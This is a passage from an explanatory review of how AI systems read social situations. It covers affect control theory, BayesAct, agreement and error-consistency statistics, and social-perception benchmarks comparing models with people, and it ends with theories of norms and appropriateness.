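Here *fᵢ* is a lasting sentiment, *τᵢ* is the matching momentary impression and *wᵢ* is a weight, usually 1. The sum covers nine values, three each for the actor, the behaviour and the object. The theory's main claim is that people act to keep deflection low. Advising a student fits people's idea of a professor better than yelling at one because it produces much less deflection. Hoey and colleagues cite many studies in which people were less likely to perform high-deflection actions, including one of mock leaders in a simulated business game.

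Hoey, MacKinnon and Schröder (2021), in *Denotative and connotative management of uncertainty*, give an example in which a librarian reprimands a bookworm. Their values make it possible to calculate the two people's part of the deflection, with every weight set to 1:

| Person | Lasting sentiment | Momentary impression | Squared differences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | (2.0, −0.46, −2.1) | (−1.0, 1.9, 3.1) | 9.0 + 5.6 + 27.0 | 41.6 |
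| Bookworm | (1.6, 0.41, −2.4) | (−1.2, 0.30, −0.10) | 7.8 + 0.0 + 5.3 | 13.1 |

The total is about 55, before adding anything for the behaviour itself. Nearly half of it comes from the rise in the librarian's activity from −2.1 to 3.1. The unkindness would probably bother many observers more than the liveliness, but equal weights don't reflect that.

Both people can then act to bring the impressions back towards the lasting sentiments. According to the equations, the librarian should ask the bookworm for advice and the bookworm should offer assistance. Each can instead change how they see the other or themselves. The identities closest to the new impressions are "hot shot" for the librarian and "truant" for the bookworm.

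An observer can change their reading of a situation by relabelling the person or the act. When a seemingly good person does something bad, the observer may decide that the person is not so good after all, or that the act was not so bad (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019, *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*). Similarly, a user who gets a cold message from a friendly supervisor may decide that the supervisor is less friendly than they seemed, or that the message was not so cold.

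But the theory leaves the hardest part of that choice, picking the verb, to whoever describes the event, and its equations only work once the verb has been chosen. "Supervisor consults employee" and "supervisor reprimands employee" would produce different impressions, and the user and the assistant disagree about which verb applies.

Researchers were also limited by vocabulary, because they could analyse an event only if its words were in the theory's dictionaries, which held a few thousand words (*How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions*, 2021). *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022) used BERT, an early language model, to extend the dictionaries.

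*Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory* (2020) connected the theory to a dialogue system to shape what the system says. The theory's equations take two identities, such as a tutor and a student, and the affective values of what one of them has just done, and predict the affective values of the other's best response. *EmoACT* (2025) used the theory to give artificial agents emotions, which arise when others' impression of an agent differs from its identity.

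### Several hypotheses at once

In the original theory, each person has a known and fixed identity. Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali's BayesAct replaces that identity with a probability distribution, so a system can consider several hypotheses about who it is dealing with. BayesAct uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent cannot see the true state, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation and picks actions with good expected results.

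BayesAct connects this method to affect control theory by assigning each combination of sentiments and impressions a weight proportional to *e*⁻ᴰ, where *D* is its deflection. A hypothesis about someone's identity therefore becomes more probable when that person's behaviour fits it. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the curt message produces a deflection of 1.0 if the supervisor is displeased and 1.7 if the supervisor is merely busy. The weights are then about 0.37 and 0.18, so the message doubles the odds of displeasure, as it did in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation.

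The model also lets an agent pursue practical goals while keeping deflection low. A tutoring system, for example, chooses how to deliver an exercise as well as which exercise to set. In the paper, the tutor might "command" the student, with values of (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6), or "suggest", with values of (1.8, 1.4, 0.8), which is almost equally powerful but much nicer. Some students respond better to a challenge and others to a suggestion, so it helps the tutor to learn which kind it has. The researchers applied BayesAct to an exam tutor and to a device that helps people with Alzheimer's disease wash their hands.

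In the 2021 version, Hoey and colleagues combine reasoning from explicit facts with culturally shared feelings, and the balance depends on how certain each is. When the facts are unclear, the shared feelings count for more. This often works well in a familiar culture, but those feelings include prejudices, and one of the paper's examples is the feeling that someone in a "hoodie" is about to commit a crime. An assistant given only five words from a supervisor would likewise rely mostly on how people feel about supervisors in general, but the user needs a judgement about this particular supervisor.

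### What language models change

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When it processes the supervisor's message, it turns the words into long lists of numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, so no designer has to specify a score for adversity or an entry for reprimands. The model's reading of the message is implicit in the numbers and in the text it produces.

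This removes several of the problems above. The user can type "I still haven't sent Friday's report", and the model can take that into account even though nobody planned for late reports. It needs no dictionary of rated words or catalogue of practices. But people can no longer look up the adversity score or the chosen practice to see what went wrong, which was the main advantage of the older systems. To recover some of this ability, researchers ask language models to write explicit descriptions.

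*Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), a study of mental health, does this for situation profiles. It prompts the language model DeepSeek-R1 separately for each of the eight characteristics, giving it the relevant items from Rauthmann's questionnaire and two worked examples. The model returns a score from 1 to 9, a justification, and the phrases in the text that support the score. An assistant that did the same with the supervisor's message might cite "need to talk" as evidence of adversity, and the user could see that it had overlooked the deadline.

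This method avoids the fixed list of features that limited Kola's predictions, but the earlier point about *g*(*x*) still applies. Although *x* now includes everything in the text, and the model can add general knowledge about how offices work, the profile cannot reflect a particular fact that nobody has mentioned.

*HEART-Bench* (2026) uses the same eight characteristics to design tests for language models. Its scenarios were meant to cover a wide range of situations, so two doctoral-level psychology researchers rated all 64 on each characteristic, using a 7-point scale. They reassessed any rating on which they differed by more than one point. Having human experts provide the profiles avoids relying on language models to judge the material used to test them.

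Language models can also supply the ratings that affect control theory needs. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's emotional ratings of words and images often correlated with people's at 0.9 or higher. *Affective connotations according to LLMs* (Combs, Dametto and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 in English, French and German on the kinds of words the theory uses, including identities, behaviours and settings. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, but they tended to be too extreme and were generally better in English.

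If a model rated everything a fifth more extremely than people do, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. But deflection is a sum of squares, so it would rise by 44 per cent if the lasting sentiments and the momentary impressions were both exaggerated this much. In BayesAct, larger deflections would also make the system too confident in whichever hypothesis fitted best. The psychologist Petrasch, in *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments*, warns more generally that correlating a model's judgements of people or situations with a human standard can lead to wrong conclusions. He proposes also analysing which cues people and models rely on.

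Combs and colleagues also found that the relations between the three dimensions in the models' ratings only loosely resembled those in people's ratings. A model might rank words well on each scale and still be wrong about, for example, how often powerful roles are also pleasant. A system that used these ratings to infer identities could therefore make mistakes that word-by-word comparisons would not reveal.

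### Records of who knows what

Among the older representations, a situation profile describes what a situation means to the user, while practices and shared sentiments describe what members of a group generally expect. None of them is mainly a record of who knows which facts in a particular exchange, such as the one about the missed deadline.

*Social World Models* (2025) proposes such a record. A language model reads a written account of an interaction and records, step by step, the state of the environment, what each participant observes and does, and optionally their mental states. The record is meant to hold only the necessary fields and to let people check it directly, which they cannot do with a model's internal numbers. A second model can then use the record to predict what the participants will do and observe next.

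In the running example, the environment would include a report that was due on Friday and has not arrived. The user's observations would include the message and the fact that the report is late, while the assistant's would include only the message. Someone who saw this record would understand why the two readings differ. As with profiles, though, the record could include the late report only if the written account mentioned it.

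Other recent work trains models on similar records. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) represents each step of an interaction by the scene, an observation, an estimate of mental states, an action, a line of dialogue and an evaluation. The evaluation includes how well the agent understood the situation and how satisfied the other characters were. These records are more structured than ordinary chat logs.

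*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, explains why it helps to keep such a record separate from the conversation. The wording can vary, but the underlying goals, beliefs, relationships and norms have to stay consistent. If the supervisor is angry about Friday at the start of a simulated exchange, a politer second message should not make the anger disappear without explanation. The survey also notes that beliefs about a social situation affect it, as in Merton's example of the bank, so a useful record has to change as the participants act on their readings.

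If a language model writes a sensible profile and then drafts a reply separately, the reply may not be based on the profile. Making the system reason from what it wrote can reduce this risk. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model reads about a situation and writes a small model of the person in it, which can include the person's beliefs, goals and the effort different actions take. The system then uses that model to infer the person's mental state from what they do. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can examine the assumptions that produced it.

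One of those assumptions is that people are approximately rational, meaning that their beliefs fit what they have seen and they choose efficient ways to reach their goals. This works well for someone walking towards an object they want. It is riskier for a five-word message that a supervisor may have typed between other tasks, because a system that looks for an efficient reason for the curtness may infer displeasure when the supervisor was only in a hurry. The system would have to allow for haste, for instance by taking into account the time a busy person would need to write a longer message.

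## How closely AI systems' readings match people's

An assistant can describe the supervisor's message in detail and still read it differently from most people. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing people and AI systems the same material, asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. People also disagree with one another, which makes the results harder to judge.

### How to measure a match

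Some questions about a social situation have a factual answer, such as whether two people have met before. For these questions, researchers can measure accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

Many other questions, such as how hostile someone seems, have no factual answer. For these, researchers usually ask several people to rate each item, average their ratings and calculate how strongly a system's ratings correlate with that average. As with the language models' ratings of words, the correlation can be high even when the system's ratings are consistently too high or too extreme.

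When the answers are categories, such as "rebuke" or "routine", the simplest measure is how often two readers agree. This can mislead if one category is very common. Suppose two people each sort 100 messages from managers, and each calls 90 of them routine. Even if they sorted at random, they would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

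*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance. *κ* is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. If the two people agree on 90 messages, *κ* is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much lower than the raw agreement rate of 0.90.

Other statistics define chance agreement differently, and the choice of statistic matters most when one answer is very common or very rare. In simulations with noisy ratings, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) found that one measure fell in such cases, another rose and a third stayed the same. The paper therefore advises against universal cut-offs for "good" or "poor" agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where the raters disagree.

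### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A system's score is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on the same measure. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) raises the question of what it means for a system if human raters agree 70 per cent of the time, and what the best possible score would then be.

How closely a system matches people depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with the majority. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who see only the supervisor's message read it as a rebuke and 30 per cent as a request to meet, and that every other message in the test divides people in the same proportions. Two people picked at random agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A system that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a randomly picked person 70 per cent of the time, and no system can do better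 without information about which person it has to match. The same system scores 100 per cent if researchers compare it with the majority's answer.

The system agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but only because it never gives the minority answer. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a similar result for four people and an automatic judge who scored 168 images. Pairs of people had an average weighted kappa of 0.53, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person but 0.73 with the majority of the four, which was higher than for any two people.

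Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, measured a ceiling for social ratings. They asked the model to rate 138 features, from crying to moral righteousness, in 468 still images and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films. The main results come from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model than the one in the title. The researchers averaged its answers over five runs and compared them with the average of ten people's ratings. The table gives the average correlation across 136 features, leaving out two that people never saw in the material.

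| Comparison | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| The model with the average of ten people | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The average of five people with the average of five others | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The model's ratings were closer to people's average ratings than a single person's were for 95 per cent of the features in images and 85 per cent in videos. Santavirta and colleagues conclude that its image ratings were about as reliable as the average ratings of five people.

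That conclusion is somewhat generous, because the model was compared with an average of ten people, which contains less random variation than an average of five and is therefore easier to correlate with. If people's individual deviations are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the correlation between two averages of ten at 2 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.86, for images. The average of five people should then correlate with an average of ten at roughly √(0.75 × 0.86) = 0.80. A system that captured everything people's ratings have in common could reach √0.86, or about 0.93. These rough estimates suggest that the model had more room to improve than the table implies.

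The model did worst on "ignoring someone" in videos, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for crying. It also did considerably worse than a single person on yelling and whispering. The researchers gave it eight still frames from each clip and a transcript, which don't record how loudly someone spoke. Some of the mismatch therefore came from missing information, as with the supervisor's message.

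### Why errors say more than accuracy

Two readers who are both correct must have given the same answer, so their agreement shows nothing beyond their accuracy. But they can be wrong in different ways. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* with two image classifiers of almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other for books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand.

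A common measure of this kind is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It applies Cohen's kappa to whether two readers are right or wrong on the same items. If their accuracies are *pₐ* and *p_b*, the overlap expected by chance is:

*pₑ* = *pₐp_b* + (1 − *pₐ*)(1 − *p_b*)

Error consistency can vary even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a person and a system each read 80 out of 100 situations correctly. The expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they misread the same 20 situations, the observed overlap and the error consistency are both 1. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about four, and the error consistency will be about 0. If they share no errors, the observed overlap is 0.60 and the error consistency is −0.25.

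At that accuracy, −0.25 is also the lowest possible value. As *Beyond accuracy* points out, kappa corrects for accuracy but isn't independent of it, so a kappa value means little without the accuracies used to calculate it.

Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each reader gave. Suppose the supervisor wants to offer the user a promotion, but the user expects a rebuke and the assistant expects a scheduling chat. Both are wrong, so error consistency counts this as agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore propose misclassification agreement, which calculates kappa for the readers' answers only on items that both got wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses the same measure for the same reason. The measure needs at least three possible answers, since with two, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

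Xu and colleagues also compare how two systems distribute their errors across categories. This works even when the systems judged different items, so researchers can use it with older published results. In their image tests, two people or two models tended to make more similar errors than a person and a model did.

People's errors also differ from one another's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average error consistency of only 0.489 between pairs of people on a visual task, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. *LAION-C* (2025), using a different visual task, reports 0.15 to 0.45 between people and image-recognition models, which seems less low next to the average between people than next to the theoretical maximum of 1.

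Errors similar to people's are not always desirable in an AI system. If an assistant misread the same messages as its user, the user could anticipate its mistakes more easily, but the assistant could not catch the mistakes the user makes.

### Telling friends from strangers

In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether observers could tell if two people already knew each other, a question with a factual answer. They used 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half already acquainted and half meeting for the first time. Every pair discussed the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic offered few clues and observers had to rely on how the two people interacted.

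About 90 people judged clips in each of three formats: transcript, audio alone, and video with sound. The researchers also tested 26 models from seven companies. The table compares the most accurate model in each format with the human crowd, the majority vote of the 25 to 35 people who judged each clip.

| Format | Reader | Accuracy | Familiar pairs recognised | Strangers recognised | *d′* | *c* |
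|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Crowd | 51.0% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Text | Best model | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Audio | Crowd | 63.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Audio | Best model | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Video | Crowd | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Video | Best model | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

None of the differences in accuracy between the crowd and the best model was statistically significant, but with only 96 pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the best video model runs from 56.8 to 75.3 per cent. The comparison also favours the models because the best of several was picked after their scores were known. Only three models, all from Google, did significantly better than chance, and none of them worked from text.

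The crowd and the best models made different kinds of errors. In video, the crowd recognised familiar pairs and strangers about equally well, while the best model recognised almost all the strangers but fewer than half of the familiar pairs.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two categories apart from a preference for one answer. Let *H* be the share of familiar pairs that a reader calls familiar and *F* the share of strangers that the reader calls familiar. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then:

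*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the reader separates the categories better, and a positive *c* means the reader favours "stranger". In video, the best model separated the categories about as well as the crowd did but needed much more evidence before it answered "familiar". Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reader with a *d′* of 1.12 and no preference for either answer would be right about 71 per cent of the time, almost the same as the crowd.

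This resembles the earlier Bayes calculation, in which the user and the assistant gave the supervisor's curtness the same weight but started from different odds. Girard and colleagues describe the models as behaving as if strangers were more common. They doubt that the models had learned how often people on recordings are strangers, because the preference varied too much between models. In audio, one model called every pair familiar, and another said "strangers" every time it answered. A designer could correct such a preference without improving the model's ability to tell strangers from familiar pairs, but would need to know how common strangers are where people will use it.

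People also gained more from video than the models did. Individuals' estimated accuracy was 50.0 per cent with text, 56.6 with audio and 60.9 with video. The highest model score was 66.7 per cent with both audio and video. Of the models tested in both formats, Gemini Flash improved from 63.5 per cent with audio to 66.7 with video, while Gemini Pro fell from 66.7 to 57.3 and Meta's Muse Spark from 57.3 to 54.2. The researchers did not identify which visible signals helped people.

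Despite these differences, people and models tended to do worse on the same pairs. Among pairs of the same type, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.61 in text, 0.58 in audio and 0.44 in video. Most people misjudged a few pairs in every format, so even a large group can be consistently wrong. The human raters all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may rely on different cues.

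### From recognising a cue to using it

A system can recognise a cue and then fail to act on it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Read the Room?* with AgentVISS, a set of 240 scenes based on the first season of the sitcom *Friends*. Seven models played the characters in conversations and received computer-generated pictures of the group and of each character. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture suggest otherwise. A model playing Monica should respond to his mood as well as his words.

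Each model played the scenes in two ways. In one, it described the visible expressions and postures in words, then used the description when deciding what to say. In the other, it received the pictures directly. Three AI judges then marked whether the character had achieved each task. A partial success earned a quarter of the credit for a full one.

The largest difference was in interaction regulation, a task that tests whether a character adjusts to what others say and show. The models averaged 49.60 out of 100 when they described the pictures first and 31.21 when they received the pictures directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with scores of 71.75 and 34.10. On the other tasks, the average difference was less than two points.

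Claude could recognise the expressions when the task required a description, but it often failed to use them otherwise. The researchers rated descriptions from four models on a scale of 1 to 3, and Claude's averaged 2.94, so poor recognition cannot explain its result. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 2.09 and gained only 6.45 points from describing the pictures, so it may have had trouble recognising the cues as well as using them.

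The judges may have exaggerated the gap because they could read the characters' private thoughts. If a model had just described a frown, the thoughts it wrote for a character would probably be more likely to mention it. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were also among the models tested. Wan and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so there is no human score against which to judge a result of 49.60.

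Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 176 publications in *The Social Gaze of LLMs* and found that most systems convert images and sound into text before reasoning about them, which they argue removes subtle cues. In AgentVISS, however, the models made better use of the cues that remained after the conversion. For the same reason, an assistant might call the supervisor's message curt if asked about its tone but write a cheerful reply if asked only for a draft.

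Multiple-choice questions can hide other weaknesses. In *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026), models answered 943 four-option questions, such as why an audience was laughing, about 145 one-minute videos of social interactions. With transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 82.08 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for people without special training. Newer models may well have closed that gap.

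A much smaller language model, given text but no video, scored 64.64 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so a system can answer many of these questions from the words and general knowledge alone.

Mathur and colleagues also asked models to describe the interactions, and people rated the descriptions out of 30. Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2.5-VL answered similar shares of the multiple-choice questions correctly, at 68.42 and 70.00 per cent, but the ratings of their descriptions differed more than those results would suggest. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 14.84 for general descriptions and 8.91 for descriptions of what mattered for a particular question, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 23.24 and 23.49.

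The study also tried AI models as judges of the descriptions. For every aspect of the descriptions, at least one AI judge agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. The study measured agreement with an F1 score, which is the share of two raters' positive verdicts that match. This score doesn't correct for chance, so if people approve of 80 per cent of descriptions, a judge that approves of everything scores 0.89. The AI judges did give low marks to descriptions of the wrong video, but they were usually more generous than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own general descriptions 29.96 out of 30, while people gave them 26.14.

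### Scoring a person and a system as a pair

Scores that compare a model with a crowd cannot show whether the model reads situations the way a particular user does. In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) propose the Tacit Understanding Index, a score for each pair of a person and an AI agent.

The researchers adapted the task from the party game *Wavelength*, in which players place an idea on a line between two opposites. One item was "A coworker takes credit for your idea", with "Confront them directly" at one end and "Let it go to avoid tension" at the other. The study had 241 human participants and 200 agents, each a language model with an invented personal history. The researchers ran the agents on four models and used Qwen3-14B for the main analysis. People and agents placed the items without seeing each other's answers.

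If *y_h* is the person's placement and *yₐ* the agent's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the index is the average closeness of their placements over *n* items:

TUX = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − |*y_h* − *yₐ*|)

For example, a user might put the supervisor's message at 0.9 on a scale from "routine" to "rebuke", and an assistant at 0.2. Their score for that item would be 0.3.

Li and colleagues expected people to match agents with similar personalities more closely. They paired each person with the agent nearest to them on eight traits and found an average index of 0.667, compared with 0.651 across all agents. The difference was statistically reliable but small, equivalent to about three points on the 200-point slider participants used.

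Two parties who placed every item at random would score about 0.667 on this index, because two random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart. A score of 0.667 therefore doesn't mean that a pair understood each other two-thirds of the time. An agent that always chose the middle would average 0.75 against random placements. People don't place items at random, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why an index of this kind needs a correction for chance.

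The same feature may explain why the study found that people who were more confident in their answers matched the agents less well. Confidence was the strongest predictor of how well they matched in the fullest statistical model, and Li and colleagues found that confident people tended to choose more extreme positions. An agent that stays near the middle will be further from those people whether or not it understands them.

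Overall personality distance explained about 7 per cent of the variation in the index. A model with separate traits, decision-making styles and confidence explained 19 per cent. Most of the variation in how well a particular person and agent agree therefore comes from factors outside these profiles, or from chance.

The instructions also differed, with people guessing where a like-minded peer would place each item and agents answering from their own invented perspective. The coworker item is about how to respond, which is closer to predicting norms than to reading a situation. A high index can show at most that readings match, not that they are shared, because neither side has any evidence of what the other thinks.

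### When there is no single correct reading

People sometimes have good reasons to read a situation differently, so an average or majority answer, though convenient to score against, can leave out reasonable readings. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of a request that one person finds polite and another finds neutral. A system that gives either answer with certainty misrepresents how people see the request. Researchers call this kind of disagreement human label variation, and some score systems against the full distribution of human answers.

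Suppose that six out of ten people read the supervisor's message as a rebuke and four read it as a request to meet. Three systems give different probabilities of a rebuke:

| System | Probability of a rebuke | Scored against the majority | Distance from the human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Correct | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | Correct | 0.00 |
| C | 0.45 | Wrong | 0.15 |

A and B score equally well against the majority's reading, and C fails. B scores best against the spread of people's readings, with C well ahead of A.

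The difference can affect what an assistant does. With the scores for replies in the first section, all three systems would choose the sober reply, because each assigns a rebuke a probability above one in eight. But an assistant told that the message was routine could switch to the cheerful reply and gain one point. The expected gain from asking the user is therefore 0.40 points for B and 0.55 for C, both well above the assumed deduction of 0.1 for asking. For A the expected gain is zero, and a majority score would never penalise it for failing to ask.

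*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) adds that majority labels can make models reproduce the majority's perspective and lose everyone else's. A system trained on single answers also may not learn how people's answers vary. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) tested models on how sentences relate to each other. The probabilities from a model trained on single answers matched the distribution of human answers less well than those from the other models. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that, in research on language models as raters, the models only partly matched patterns of human disagreement.

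The case for matching the majority answer is that some disagreement is error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what people believe is the right answer from differences in how reliably they express that belief, and adds that some items are harder for everyone. A system that reproduced the full spread of human answers would also reproduce people's mistakes, as it would in FriendBench, where each pair either had or had not met.

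Measuring a spread also takes many raters. If people in general were evenly divided over a message, ten raters would split five to five only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a researcher would record a majority that doesn't exist in the wider population. Small samples are therefore risky for either method, but a majority label hides the problem because it records a six-to-four split the same way as a unanimous answer.

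*Rethinking Ground Truth* suggests testing AI systems separately on items where people agree and items where they don't. The majority's answer is a reasonable target when people agree. When they don't, the spread of their answers is usually a better target, unless there is a fact to check or the disagreement comes mostly from carelessness.

An assistant that perfectly matches the spread of people's readings may still not help an individual user. If six people in ten are sure that the message is a rebuke and the other four are equally sure that it isn't, an assistant that puts the probability at 60 per cent reflects the group's split, but nobody in the group holds that view. People can also choose the same answer for different reasons, which *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) calls within-label variation. One person might choose "rebuke" because of the missing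 greeting, while the user chooses it because of Friday's report. A test would record a match, but the assistant needs to know the user's reason to work out what the reply should address.

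## Agreeing on the right response

Once the assistant takes Friday's report into account, it and the user can agree that the supervisor is displeased but still disagree about how to reply. The user may want to apologise at once, while the assistant may suggest explaining the delay, or confirming a time and waiting for the supervisor to raise the subject.

Part of this disagreement may be about consequences, since an apology could calm the supervisor or invite a longer reprimand. The rest is about what is proper. In some offices, an employee who misses a deadline seems evasive if they don't bring it up first. In others, an excuse sent the night before a meeting looks like an attempt to get out of the meeting. Each office has a norm, a standard of what is appropriate for a given person in a given situation, and employees use it to decide how to reply to a displeased supervisor. To identify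 that norm, the user and the assistant would have to know what employees there usually do and how colleagues react when someone does otherwise.

### The theory of appropriateness

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose that people rarely calculate how to respond to a situation. Instead, they continue a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. On this account, people identify the situation, consider who they are in it, and then answer the question, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A narrower follow-up paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), concentrates on human behaviour.

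Identifying the situation produces a reading. The other two steps explain why people with the same reading can act differently.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the process with a woman called Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. She recalls that she is hungry and likes apples, so she most likely eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but it would come to mind whenever apples did, whereas Bob's request matters only today. If there were a plate instead of a banana, Alice would not need to remember that plates are inedible, because years of experience have already trained that knowledge into the part of her mind that completes the pattern.

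For simplicity, the theory assumes that adults who share a language and culture would complete most everyday patterns in nearly the same way, so they behave differently mainly because they remember different things. The user may remember that when a colleague explained a late report by email, the supervisor called the colleague defensive. The assistant has no such memory, so it completes the pattern with what employees generally do. It could agree completely with the user about the supervisor's mood and still draft an explanation.

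Whether behavior is appropriate depends on three kinds of context. The first is the immediate situation, since loud talk that is fine outdoors is rude in a cinema. The second is each person's identity and role, so a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not. The third is the wider culture, since smiling at strangers seems warm in one society and flirtatious in another. For the supervisor's message, the context would include the hour and the medium, the user's rank and length of service, and the customs of the country and the profession.

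It is hard to say who is acting when an assistant writes in someone else's name. "A person such as I" most naturally means an employee in the user's position. But *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of models acting on people's behalf in economic games, raises the possibility that people regard a language model as exempt from human moral roles, or that they expect it to follow norms more strictly than a person would. A supervisor who learned that an assistant had written the apology might judge it by either standard.

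In this theory, a habit becomes a norm through sanctions, which are expressions of approval or disapproval, from a smile or a piece of gossip to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. If everyone in the office signs emails with a first name but nobody minds when someone doesn't, signing that way is only a convention, which people copy because others have done it before.

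People also learn from sanctions aimed at others. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. The user might learn the office norm without ever having been late, by overhearing "You'd think he would have said sorry first".

### Norms as costs

The main alternative is the rational-choice account, in which people list their options, estimate the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. The earlier calculation with scores for a cheerful and a sober reply worked this way. In this account, departing from a norm lowers an option's value. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes a version in which a person who does *c* when the norm is *c*\* loses *γ*(*c* − *c*\*)² in value to guilt, shame or embarrassment,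 where *γ* is that person's sensitivity to the norm.

To see what the formula implies, let *c* be the number of sentences of explanation in the reply. Suppose that each sentence relieves the user's anxiety by one point and that the office norm is a single sentence. The user then wants to maximise

*c* − *γ*(*c* − 1)²

which is greatest at *c* = 1 + 1/(2*γ*). Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 writes two sentences, and someone with a sensitivity of 0.25 writes three. Both know that the norm is one. An assistant that works out the norm perfectly will still misjudge what its user wants to send if it doesn't know how much the user minds departing from it.

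Leibo and colleagues object that someone outside the theory has to supply these numbers. Small changes to them can reverse a prediction, and no one has a principled way of reducing the stakes in a workplace to a few payoffs. Their own account allows tastes to form through experience and culture. They accept that incentives affect people, but claim that pattern completion explains the same facts more simply, and that weighing expected values is another learned procedure, which people use where their culture treats it as appropriate.

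The claim to simplicity is debatable. A pattern-completing network that has absorbed a whole culture contains far more than a table of payoffs does, so the theory moves its assumptions into the training data rather than removing them. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any action can be described after the fact as a likely continuation. Leibo and colleagues do offer some conjectures that could be proven false. One is that newcomers to a group will adopt its existing norms, which Leibo and colleagues expect them to do by watching whom the group sanctions. Recent experiments with AI agents bear on that conjecture.

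### Following institutions instead of a list

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield starts from rational choice, but her conclusion fits either account. In her work with the political scientist Barry Weingast, self-interested people maintain a norm by punishing those who break it, with anything from mockery to exclusion. This works only if they punish the same things, so a group needs some process for classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. Hadfield calls any such process an institution. This includes courts and legislatures, but also a conversation about whether it was all right for a co-worker to leave the milk out.

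In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that an AI system should be able to work out what a community currently treats as acceptable, as a person can after moving to an unfamiliar place. She thinks AI developers should stop trying to build in values extracted from people's heads or from a written constitution. Her example is a worker paid only for the number of boxes they carry across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because they can imagine what the employer and everyone else would say if it broke. A robot that has learned only to maximise the number of boxes would knock the vase over.

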